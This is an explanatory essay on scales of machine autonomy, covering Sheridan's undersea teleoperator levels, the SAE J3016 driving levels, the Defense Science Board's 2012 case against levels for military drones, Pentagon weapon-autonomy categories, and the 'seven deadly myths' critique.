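# Arguments for and against abandoning levels of autonomy

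## What a level of autonomy is

A level of autonomy is a numbered grade for how much of a task a machine does without a person. Carmakers, aircraft engineers, armed forces and developers of AI agents all use such grades, usually on a scale from full human control to no human involvement. The best-known scale runs from 0 to 5 and describes driving. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, usually speak of levels of *automation*. The driving standard also avoids the word "autonomous", because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

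Since 2012, a US defence advisory board and some human-factors researchers and social scientists have argued that people should stop using these scales. Meanwhile, regulators have written them into binding rules. What the two sides disagree about depends a good deal on which scale they mean and what they want it for.

### Dividing a task between person and machine

Every scale of autonomy rests on an older design problem, function allocation, which means deciding which functions of a task go to people and which to machines. For a robot arm on an unmanned submarine to retrieve a lost object, someone or something has to search the seabed, recognise the object, choose a grip, close the claw and notice if the object slips. A designer can give the grip to the computer and leave recognition to an operator on the ship, or do the reverse, and each split leaves the operator with a different job, sometimes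 a strange one. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Undersea arms are also where the first famous scale comes from. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and asked how the operator's control changes with the degree of automation. (A teleoperator is a machine that a person works from a distance.) Engineers of the time could not build a robot that would do one-off undersea jobs alone, so the practical question was how much computer help to add to a machine that a person still ran. The field credits the report with a list of ten levels, which later authors have reworded more than once. Five of the rungs, in plain words:

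- **Level 1.** The person makes all the decisions, without help from the computer.
- **Level 5.** The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- **Level 6.** The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.
- **Level 7.** The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards what it did.
- **Level 10.** The computer does the whole job if its own program so determines, and the program also determines whether the person hears about it.

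If the operator has left the desk and doesn't respond, the action is blocked at Level 5 but goes ahead at Level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 have the computer do the same work and differ only in whether it reports to the person always, on request, or at its own discretion. The ten levels therefore track both who has authority over the action and how much the person gets to know about it.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, the report containing Sheridan's list of numbered levels, dates from 15 July 1978, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which keeps a copy. Some later authors date numbered levels to the 1990s, probably because they found the list in one of Sheridan's restatements.

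### The six driving levels

For road vehicles, the reference text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE International is a professional association of engineers that writes voluntary technical standards. It first issued J3016 in January 2014, largely adopting an existing set of levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth at the top. The latest edition is from April 2021. Its counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still in force but under review in September 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor in preparation since August 2023.

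The definitions rely on three terms. The *driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as place, weather, speed, time of day or type of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Fallback* is what happens when the system fails or leaves those conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the vehicle to a stable stop, for instance on the shoulder of the road.

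The levels then follow from who does what.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
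| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Two of the boundaries matter more than the rest. Between Levels 2 and 3, the job of watching the road passes from the person to the system. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver is still driving, because the system can miss things and need not give any warning when it does. Between Levels 3 and 4, responsibility for fallback also passes to the system. If a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams encounters a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person in the driver's seat takes over and steers around the wreck. A Level 4 taxi that develops a fault in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help without anyone on board having to do anything.

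A system that can stop itself safely most of the time may still be Level 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, gave SAE International's magazine editors the example of a bridge with no shoulder. If the system cannot guarantee a safe stop there, a person has to be ready to take over everywhere. Even a Level 5 car does not have to drive in all conditions. The benchmark is a typically skilled human driver, so the car may wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

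NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, simplifies the six levels further for the public. Its *Levels of Automation* gives the person in the car only three different instructions. At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the person is the driver and is told "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the person is a stand-in who must be available to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system drives and the person is a passenger.

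Most cars on sale with automated features belong in the lower half of the table. In 2021, Wendling placed both Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at Level 2. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in its guide to the classification, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, that Honda became the first maker to sell a Level 3 car in 2021 and that Mercedes-Benz followed in 2023. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the current example of Level 4. According to Kommersant, no system had reached Level 5 as of early 2026.

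People who read about the levels in the news often misunderstand them in ways that SAE International tried to prevent. A level describes a feature, and describes a whole car only in special cases. One car can offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of whichever feature is engaged. The level also doesn't measure how much automation the car contains. Automatic emergency braking and stability control don't raise it because they act only momentarily, and ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it does not react to traffic.

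The manufacturer assigns a level to state what the feature is designed to do and what the user is supposed to do. Nobody can measure the level or conclusively verify it with tests. For example, a prototype with a safety driver at the wheel is Level 4 if its maker is developing a Level 4 product, and a person who dozes off in a Level 3 car still counts, for classification, as ready to take over. The levels therefore describe intended roles well, but a label by itself is weak evidence of what will happen on the road.

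The classification can depend on details that a passenger would not notice. Wendling gave the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone at a control centre steers it round the car with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends it instructions and it makes the manoeuvre by itself.

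SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, it combined two separate questions in a single set of levels, namely how large a role the system has and under what conditions it can perform that role. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. An accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 therefore needs the design domain as well as the level, although in ordinary speech people tend to give only the level.

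### Numbers that rank and numbers that name

Whether "higher" means anything on such a scale depends on how the scale uses numbers. An *ordinal* scale puts things in order without saying how far apart they are. On a menu that marks dishes with one, two or three chillies, a three-chilli dish is hotter than a two-chilli dish by some unspecified amount, and the order ranks only heat, not quality. A *nominal* scale uses numbers only as names. The number 12 bus goes somewhere different from the number 4, but the numbers don't rank the routes.

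The 1978 list reads naturally as ordinal, since the higher levels generally leave the operator with less say or less information. The driving levels are harder to classify. SAE International calls them nominal, but they are numbered 0 to 5, and more columns of the table read "System" as the levels rise. The levels can rank how much of the driving task and its fallback the system takes on without ranking quality, safety or sophistication. Much of the disagreement over levels comes from readers who assume that a higher level is also better, safer or more sophisticated.

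The scale has no fractional levels, because a Level 2.5 would need a person who is halfway between having to watch the road and not having to. Wendling told SAE International, "There are no in-betweens!" about the industry's habit of advertising "Level 2-Plus". Carmakers still use such labels. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* mentions "L2.9" among the sales slogans that new Chinese rules are meant to end.

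### What people use a scale for

A single scale ends up doing several jobs, and it can do one of them well and another badly.

The simplest use of a level is to describe a system. "Level 3" is shorthand for who steers, who watches and who deals with problems, so two engineers who both know J3016 can use the term without spelling this out. People also use levels to plan development. A team planning a Level 3 motorway feature knows from the level that it must design a request to intervene and give the person time to respond. SAE International lists both uses among the purposes of its levels, along with helping lawmakers decide which systems a rule covers.

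That legal use has grown. A legal threshold is a point at which a rule changes who owes which duties, and the numbered levels give regulators thresholds that are already defined. In August 2026 China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. According to City News Service, it is one of two standards, with the rules for Level 2 systems taking effect in January 2027 and those for Levels 3 and 4, which give carmakers some legal responsibility, in July 2027. This use is in some tension with J3016, the source of the levels, which presents them as technical rather than legal and leaves the manufacturer to assign them. Under rules of this sort, the manufacturer has a financial stake in which level it assigns.

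Levels can serve two further purposes that SAE does not list. One is to show where technology is heading. Božović uses the scale this way when asking what a Level 4 car would need to become a Level 5, and product planners and military planners have read scales the same way. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, objected to the use of Sheridan's list as a development roadmap. The other purpose is to predict how operators will perform. A level would be very useful to a hospital or an airline if it predicted how alert staff would be when the machine failed. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a scale can describe systems clearly without predicting this.

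### Three things "abandon levels" can mean

Critics who want to be rid of levels do not all want the same thing.

The mildest demand is to stop using levels to guide design. On this view, engineers should start with the work that people and machines have to do together and decide case by case how to divide it, without first choosing a level to aim for. The labels could still be used to describe the finished product in brochures or statutes.

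Another demand is to keep the categories but name them instead of numbering and ranking them, so that nobody could mistake one for an advance on another. This would require little change for driving. Each of the six levels already has a name, J3016 heads its definitions "Level or Category", and the 2021 edition relies on two unnumbered terms, "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2 and "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5. The Open Road Law Blog, which follows vehicle regulation, said the new "driver support" label removed the confusion caused by earlier editions, which had called Level 1 systems automated.

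The most radical proposal is to abandon discrete categories altogether. Instead of a level or class, each system would have an autonomy profile that separately describes which functions it performs, under what conditions, with how much outside help, and who is responsible when it fails. Such a profile can record differences that any short list of categories must leave out.

An argument for one of these demands may not support the others. Proof that levels mislead designers would not be a reason to remove "Level 3" from a traffic code. If the problem is that readers mistake the numbers for ranks, replacing the numbers with names would fix it, and the categories could stay. Only an objection to the claim that systems fall into a few sharply separated kinds supports the radical demand to abandon the categories themselves. That demand is also the hardest to justify, because a rule that moves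 liability from driver to manufacturer has to draw its line somewhere.

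## The Defense Science Board's 2012 recommendation

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board report on drones and other unmanned vehicles, advised the US Department of Defense (DoD) to stop using levels of autonomy. The US military had 54 unmanned systems deployed in 2001 and nearly 8,000 in 2011. The department doesn't have to follow the board's advice, but the report matters here because later critics of levels drew on it, and because its claim that scales of autonomy had made real military systems worse can in principle be checked.

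### The task force and its brief

An under secretary of defense commissioned the study in March 2010. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of Draper Laboratory chaired the task force. The other ten members included computer scientists, retired generals and an admiral, and employees of defense contractors such as Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. One of them, David Woods of Ohio State University, studied how people work with automation, and the Defense Science Board cites his work many times. The report's central idea is that designers should treat the people and machines doing a job as one joint system. Woods had co-written a book on that idea, *Joint Cognitive Systems*, in 2006.

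The under secretary asked the task force to review autonomy technology and the armed services' plans for it, identify missed opportunities, and consider the effects on staffing and training and how enemies might use the same machines. He also asked for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and a roadmap for getting there. He did not ask about levels or definitions. The task force came to that subject through the information it gathered. It received 24 briefings from presenters including the services, research agencies and six companies, and finished collecting information in October 2011. It also reviewed what it calls "many" Pentagon-funded studies of levels of autonomy.

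The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* for 2011 to 2036, which the board cites, contains a typical scale of this kind. It has four levels:

- **Human operated.** A person makes all the decisions, although the machine may pass on what its sensors detect.
- **Human delegated.** The machine runs functions such as engine control once a person has switched them on.
- **Human supervised.** The machine carries out a wide range of activities within the task a person has given it, and either of them can start an action.
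- **Fully autonomous.** A person sets the goals, and the machine turns them into tasks and performs them. The person can still change the goals or step in during an emergency.

The scale has fewer levels than Sheridan's list of ten, but in both, the person does less at each successive level. Its top level is labeled "fully autonomous" even though a person still decides what the machine is for.

The services also disagreed about what autonomy was. Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013), in *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, reviewed more than 100 plans and roadmaps for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and found only 14 that dealt with autonomy specifically. They report that working groups and steering committees had debated definitions and levels for several years. Even ordinary equipment could be autonomous under one definition and not another. Under the 2011 roadmap, a system that adjusts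 its rudders to hold a GPS course is "automatic", because it follows a plan it cannot change. The Defense Science Board counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which includes the same steering system. A count of the Navy's autonomous boats could therefore depend on the definition used.

### From a vocabulary to a roadmap

The Defense Science Board argues that levels of autonomy came to be used for a purpose they don't suit. According to the board, Sheridan devised his levels to describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission, but planners turned them into a development roadmap, with the levels as milestones for engineers to reach. For example, "the computer acts unless the person stops it" adequately describes how an operator and a drone are interacting at a particular moment, but as a development goal it omits nearly everything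 the team needs, including what the mission is and what the operator must be able to see to stop the machine in time.

According to the board, people who read the list as a plan tend to make four mistakes:

- They think autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, when a computer usually takes over some functions within a task.
- They think a vehicle operates at one level.
- They think the levels are discrete, with nothing in between.
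- They think each level is harder to build than the one below it.

The airport shuttles that reached Level 4 long before any Level 3 car went on sale are a counterexample to the last of these.

The board mostly criticizes the idea that a vehicle has a single level. A mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous and others sequential, and designers can divide each one between person and computer differently. On a drone patrol, for example, the computer may fly the aircraft between waypoints and bring it home unaided if the radio link fails, while a sensor operator points the camera with little help and a person decides whether to fire. The flying belongs near the top of Sheridan's list and the camera work near the bottom, so the aircraft as a whole has no single level, and an average would describe none of its functions correctly. A function's level can also change during the mission,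 as when a pilot takes over the flying to land by hand.

This is a good argument, even without case histories to support it. It counts against a scale that grades vehicles, which is how the services were using levels, but not against one that grades single functions at a particular time. It also largely doesn't apply to the driving standard J3016, which grades features rather than cars.

The Defense Science Board adds that autonomy is a continuum, from complete human control to a machine that handles many functions under loose supervision. This fits its objection to discrete levels but is harder to reconcile with its point about simultaneous functions, which suggests that autonomy has several dimensions rather than one.

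If a programme's goal is a vehicle at a higher level of autonomy, the money and programming go into functions that the vehicle performs by itself. A display that shows a commander what the machine is doing and whether it is still pursuing the right priorities does not raise the level, and neither does a tool that helps an operator take over smoothly. The board argues that roadmaps built on levels therefore drew attention away from the joint human-machine system and towards the computer.

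The report says the result was brittle systems, which work well in the situations their designers expected and fail suddenly outside them. The military then has to assign people to handle what the machine cannot, so a machine that was supposed to save labour ends up needing more of it. Such a machine is also hard to adapt to new missions.

### Why advocates of autonomy opposed levels

The board objected to levels of autonomy but supported wider use of automation. In a covering memorandum, its chairman said the department was underusing the technology. The board lists proven functions that the services used inconsistently or not enough, among them automatic take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning and automatic return to base after a lost link. It also says that some military leaders hear the word "autonomy" and imagine computers making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled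 action.

The board thought levels made this fear worse. Commanders who see a scale that ends in "fully autonomous" conclude that engineers want to build a machine nobody controls, and the scale encourages an attitude of "us versus the computer". The board replied that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous machines just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. A soldier has a good deal of freedom in carrying out an order but still acts within rules and a chain of command.

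The comparison is useful, but it does not show that levels cause the fear. The board says that framing autonomy as levels reinforces the fear and that the effort to define autonomy "may be" contributing to it, but it supports neither claim with a survey of commanders. It also describes a more straightforward reason for distrust. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the military fielded it, and troops often first learned to use these systems in combat. A commander could reasonably be wary of such a system even without having seen a scale of autonomy.

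### The proposed replacement

The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with an autonomous systems reference framework. Under this framework, designers look at a system in three ways and state for each which functions belong to people and which to computers. They must write down and explain this function allocation, which they could leave implicit if they used a level.

The first of the three is the *cognitive echelon view*, which classifies autonomous functions by whose work they support. The pilot and the sensor operator are at the bottom and control one vehicle and its instruments. Above them, a section or team leader plans missions and coordinates several vehicles. At the top, a mission commander judges the wider situation and decides what to do when plans fail. The board found that the services had concentrated autonomy at the bottom. Commanders at the top were still matching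 dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software is well suited to that job. A scale that grades vehicles would not show this opportunity, because the software is not part of any vehicle.

The *timeline view* divides a mission into a beginning, a middle and an end. Before a flight, a computer can plan the route, prepare for contingencies, record the limits of its authority and then handle take-off. During the flight, it can follow waypoints and watch for signs that the plan is out of date. Afterwards, it can bring the aircraft home, land it and sort the collected data. The board noticed that designers had mostly automated the uneventful middle. People and computers are supposed to trade roles during the mission, so a division of work that suits take-off may not suit the time over the target.

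The last view deals with trade-offs. Adding autonomy improves one part of a system's performance but can worsen another, and the board lists five areas to check for this.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What happens when they get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected situations, against coping with surprises | The system breaks down in unfamiliar conditions |
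| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, against checking that it still makes sense | The system persists with an outdated plan |
| Impact | Central control, against decisions spread over many units | Coordination takes too many people, or the centre micromanages |
| Perspectives | Close local detail, against the wider picture | Data overwhelms people and slows their decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals, against long-term ones | Groups pass risk or blame to each other, or trust the machine too much or too little |

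Several of the board's examples involve the Predator, a large armed drone. One is a failure of perspectives, in which the aircraft collected so much data that the military needed 30 per cent more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Under responsibility, the board estimates that having the computer instead of people handle take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by about 30 per cent.

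If the Predator has too few analysts, a more autonomous aircraft could make things worse by staying up longer and sending back more video. Software that picks out the important minutes would help, and a designer can record that need in the framework but not in a level of autonomy. The board also warns against the *substitution myth*, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The drone, for example, removed a pilot from the cockpit but created a large amount of new work for analysts on the ground.

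The framework was unfinished, however. The board calls it a "candidate" and a starting point for the department to refine. One list in the report swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives given in the later discussion, which shows some haste. A more serious problem is that balancing the fitness trade-off requires, by the board's own account, a formal measure of brittleness, which it did not have. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012), the slides the two chairs used to present the findings, likewise calls for new methods of quantifying trade-offs, resilience and the cost of coordination. A procurement officer can easily write "Level 3" into a contract, but would find it much harder to specify "resilient enough" in terms that a contractor can meet and an inspector can check.

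The board could fairly answer that "Level 3" only looks precise, because it doesn't show whether the operator can do the tasks left to them. That is a reason to ask the framework's questions, but a programme could do so and still record a level. The board never explains why the framework and levels could not be used together, except to say that levels had distracted people.

### Twenty orbits that became eighty-five

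The board's most detailed example of brittleness is the number of people needed to support drones. Drone operations are counted in orbits, or combat air patrols, each of which keeps a drone on station 24 hours a day. Planners had expected 20 orbits, for reconnaissance, surveillance and finding targets. As the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went on, the mission changed to integrated sensor coverage of whole areas, and demand rose to 85 orbits. According to the Defense Science Board, this exceeded what the designers had provided for, and it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single orbit.

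An uncrewed aircraft can require this many people because most of the work is done elsewhere. Grabowski and Rajkowski note that one Predator needed four operators keeping constant watch. Mechanics maintained the aircraft. According to the board's figures, about a third of the staff supporting the Air Force's drones processed sensor data. If each of 85 orbits required 170 people, the total would be 14,450.

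The board treats this as an imbalance in fitness. The drones did their planned job well, which led commanders to ask for a bigger and different one. They could not adapt to it, so people had to make up the difference. The drones clearly had higher staffing or training costs than promised, which is one of the board's three warning signs of such an imbalance. The other two are surprising breakdowns and slowly rising complexity.

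The figure of 85 patrols was a demand, but according to an appendix to the same report, the Air Force was operating about 57 and aimed for 65 by 2013, and even 65 was an objective rather than a firm requirement. The passage also doesn't give the number of people each patrol needed when the plan was for 20 patrols. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the growth in staff came from brittleness and how much from flying more patrols. Going from 20 patrols to 57 would nearly triple the staff even if every patrol worked as designed.

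### Whether levels caused the damage

The drone example shows that unmanned aircraft can take a lot of people to run. To support the case against levels, it would also have to show that a scale of autonomy was responsible, and the report is weak on this point. In the passages where it makes its case, the Defense Science Board asserts the connection but does not name a programme that adopted a scale, state which level the programme aimed for, or trace a brittle design to that choice. The only scale it discusses there by name is Sheridan's, and it says only that most of the services' roadmaps "appear" to rely on popular versions of his work.

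The report's own chapter on acquisition explains the staffing problem differently. Troops used the drones in ways their designers had not intended, and the designers had built them as remotely operated platforms to demonstrate what such aircraft could do, with little thought about which mental tasks a computer might take over. On this account, the designers paid too little attention to autonomy of any kind, so it is hard to see how the Predator could also be an example of a programme that aimed for the top of a scale.

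The timing makes the link even harder to believe. The Predator had been flying since the mid-1990s. Grabowski and Rajkowski found that as late as 2009 the services were still mainly interested in the physical platforms, and that autonomy became a specific focus for the department only in 2011. The roadmaps of 2009 to 2011 cannot have shaped the basic design of aircraft already in combat. Earlier scales might have influenced later upgrades, but the board would have to show which scales influenced which upgrades.

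The Defense Science Board does cite evidence that automation can fail in dangerous ways. It links more autonomous platforms to new paths to failure, including friendly-fire deaths, and refers to research on the Patriot air-defence missile. It relies partly on publications by Woods, one of its own members, for its general claims about brittleness and rising staff needs. These sources may well be right about automation, but they concern what happens when designers automate without thinking about the operator, which designers can do with or without a numbered scale.

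The complaint about waste has better support. The board, whose members had spent more than a year in briefings, says it witnessed the services, and even groups within one service, spending considerable time and money on defining autonomy. The MITRE survey describes the same long debates. Neither source estimates how much was spent, and both criticize efforts to define autonomy as much as the levels themselves.

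A defender of the board could say that its diagnosis is broadly sound. The Pentagon bought vehicles first and thought about software and operators afterwards. A scale that grades vehicles reinforces that habit, so even if levels did not cause the Predator's problems, they would not help anyone avoid future ones. This seems plausible, and it supports advice to stop planning programmes around levels, the mildest demand that critics of levels make. Despite its sweeping wording, the board's recommendation fits that demand well. The framework was meant for programme managers, developers and acquisition officers, and the board was not considering whether a law might need a few clearly separated categories.

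The board also described systems as more or less autonomous. Its short section on unmanned space systems organises the subject partly by "degrees of autonomy", from limited to full, although the next chapter says that fully autonomous systems do not exist. Degrees on a continuum are consistent with rejecting discrete levels, but the board's wording shows how hard it is to discuss autonomy for long without some way of saying that one system does more by itself than another.

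### What the Pentagon kept

The first recommendation in the report's executive summary was to abandon the debate over levels and adopt the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, a summary published about a week after the report's release, does not mention this recommendation. It presents the report as a call for more autonomy and covers brittleness, proprietary software and the large volume of drone video. Human-factors researchers paid more attention to the advice on levels and soon developed the argument further.

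The department took up the board's framework more readily than its recommendation to abandon levels. By March 2015 the Pentagon had a group coordinating its research on autonomy, and the group's leader presented its plans to an industry conference. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, starts from the board's report, repeating its definition of autonomy almost word for word and listing the three parts of its framework. He also echoes its point about soldiers, saying that neither the fighter nor the machine is "truly autonomous". He leaves out the recommendation to abandon levels.

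Bornstein's roadmap has no numbered scale of autonomy. It organises the research, which had a budget of $149 million for 2015, by problem: machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. Some of its goals are very close to what the board wanted. Bornstein says the human and machine should be able to shift authority between them according to the mission and how well each is performing. In one project, an operator of several drones could either "call a play", as a coach might, and let the software work out the details, or take manual control. Such a system has no fixed level of autonomy, because the operator keeps changing how much to delegate.

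The same slides no longer number the levels, but they still order milestones by how much the machine does alone. One research programme aims for "greater levels of autonomous behavior". The testing plan puts a demonstration with "semi-autonomous" hardware in the middle term and evidence from a "fully autonomous system" in the far term. This is close to the kind of roadmap that the board had objected to, although the plan concerns testing, and a machine with less human backup does need stronger evidence before anyone relies on it.

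In 2016 the board again urged the department to move faster. David, Nielsen and Llorens, in *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy*, summarise its conclusion as a need to "accelerate" the use of autonomy, both for its military value and to stay ahead of adversaries. They refer to a spectrum of products from expert advisory systems to autonomous vehicles, which is a range of applications rather than a series of stages of development.

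*Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), written for the Air Force, is organized around three qualities of an autonomous system, which are proficiency, trustworthiness and flexibility. It divides flexibility into flexibility about tasks, peers and ways of thinking. A list of separate qualities is closer to an autonomy profile than to a ladder of levels. But the chapter on trust includes a "modified automation taxonomy", so the Air Force's thinkers were still interested in classification.

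Judging by these documents, the Pentagon did not return to numbered levels as its official plan for autonomy, though it kept using the language of more and less autonomy. Strategy documents are limited evidence of what a large department does, however, because a programme office could have written a level into a contract without it appearing in any of them.

### Categories for weapons

In November 2012, a few months after the board's report, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It sets rules for developing and fielding weapons, which the board's framework was not meant to do. The directive's categories have names instead of numbers and depend mainly on who selects the target.

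A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon lets a person monitor it and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor stands ready to stop it, is operator-supervised.

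A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it receives. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are certain operator-supervised ones, such as those that defend a crewed ship or base against an attack too fast for people to handle. When the department revised the directive in January 2023, it updated the review process and added requirements based on its ethical principles for artificial intelligence, but it kept the division between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

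These categories avoid most of what the Defense Science Board disliked about levels. They cover one function, the selection and engagement of targets, rather than grading a whole vehicle. A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself and still carry a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive does not present the autonomous category as a goal for designers, and the extra review gives them a reason to hesitate before designing a weapon that falls into it.

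The categories are still discrete, because an official must decide whether a particular missile needs a senior review, and a continuum would not settle that. The directive's threshold is usable, but it leaves some borderline cases, such as a weapon that an operator sends to attack a "specific group" of vehicles and that chooses among them on arrival. The directive even uses the word "levels", requiring that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not number those levels, and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

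## The seven myths critique and the problem of a single scale

Human-factors researchers took up the Defense Science Board's advice within a year. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues name the board's report as the immediate reason for their article and quote its passage against levels at length. They go further than the board, arguing that a single scale fails because autonomy is not a single quantity, so a machine can have a lot of it in one sense and very little in another.

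The article is an essay in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, in a column that two of its four authors edited. It relies on argument, examples and earlier research, and reports no new experiment.

The article also gives the board less support than it seems to, because one of its four authors, David Woods, sat on the Defense Science Board's task force. Bradshaw and colleagues write that the task force "overwhelmingly and unanimously" found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems, but they do not mention that Woods took part in that judgement. The other three authors, all from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, were not members. Even so, the article is not fully independent support for the task force's conclusion. It is worth reading for the arguments that the board did not make.

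### The seven myths

The title refers to the seven deadly sins, because the authors think that believing one myth leads people into others. These are the beliefs they reject:

1. Autonomy is a single thing that varies along one dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a useful scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a separate component of a machine.
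4. Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.
6. As machines become more autonomous, they simply replace people or multiply what people can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Only the first three myths bear directly on levels of autonomy. The first is that autonomy has a single dimension. If it has more than one, a single scale cannot measure it. The second is explicitly about levels. The third, that autonomy is part of a machine's equipment, matters because people usually assign a level to the machine itself. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and its situation interact. A home thermostat needs no help to keep a house warm, but its makers did not design it to work outdoors in Antarctica, so the same device would deserve a high level in one place and a low one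 in the other.

The remaining four myths concern what machines can do and whether people should want them to do it alone. They count against a scale only if its top level overstates what machines can do alone. Someone can believe that no machine can handle every situation, and that people will always have to work alongside machines, and still find six levels useful for sorting cars.

The second myth is also worded more narrowly than its reputation suggests. It concerns the use of levels as a basis for roadmaps, which the board had objected to. A University of Colorado web page, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, shortens it to 'Clearly separated "levels of autonomy"', which turns it into a complaint about having levels at all.

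### Able to act and free to act

The case against a single dimension starts from two everyday meanings of "autonomous". One is *self-sufficiency*, as in a person who can live without a carer. For a machine, this means how far it can do its task without help. The other is *self-directedness*, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. Having one doesn't guarantee having the other, since an autonomous region may depend on the capital for most of its money, and a prisoner may be able to look after himself.

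Bradshaw and colleagues plot machines on a chart with self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical axis, and machines in each corner present a different problem.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act freely in situations it cannot handle | Poor understanding: the machine copes, but people cannot tell what it is doing or will do next |
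| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: people hold back a machine that could do the job |

A driver who naps while a Level 2 system steers is trusting it too much. Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a large team of engineers on Earth managed them in detail because a mistake could have been so serious.

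The rovers' competence does not by itself show that NASA was too cautious, and the article does not report how often they would have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting a rover choose its own path saves one day of a 90-day mission but carries a 2 per cent chance of wrecking the rover at the start. The average loss is 1.8 days, more than the day saved, so the engineers should keep control even though the rover would succeed 98 times in 100.

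The rover does, however, illustrate the measurement problem well. It can do far more without help than a cheap robot vacuum cleaner that cannot detect stairs, but if the vacuum cleaner's owner leaves it running on an upstairs landing, it has far more freedom than the rover. The question of which is "more autonomous" has no good answer. A single number would have to ignore one of these two qualities or combine them, and a reader could not tell from the combined number whether a machine had more freedom than it could safely handle.

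This argument defeats any scale meant to measure autonomy as a whole, but not a scale that measures one quality. Suitcases vary in both size and weight, and an airline can still rank them by weight. Sheridan's ten levels mostly track self-directedness, since they describe who may act and with whose permission. The driving levels in J3016 track the role that the manufacturer assigns to the system, and leave ability largely to the design domain. Bradshaw and colleagues are therefore too quick to say that once the idea of a single dimension has gone, they shouldn't have to argue much against levels. Levels mislead when people read a grade for one quality as a grade for the other, as when they hear "Level 4" and imagine a car that can go anywhere.

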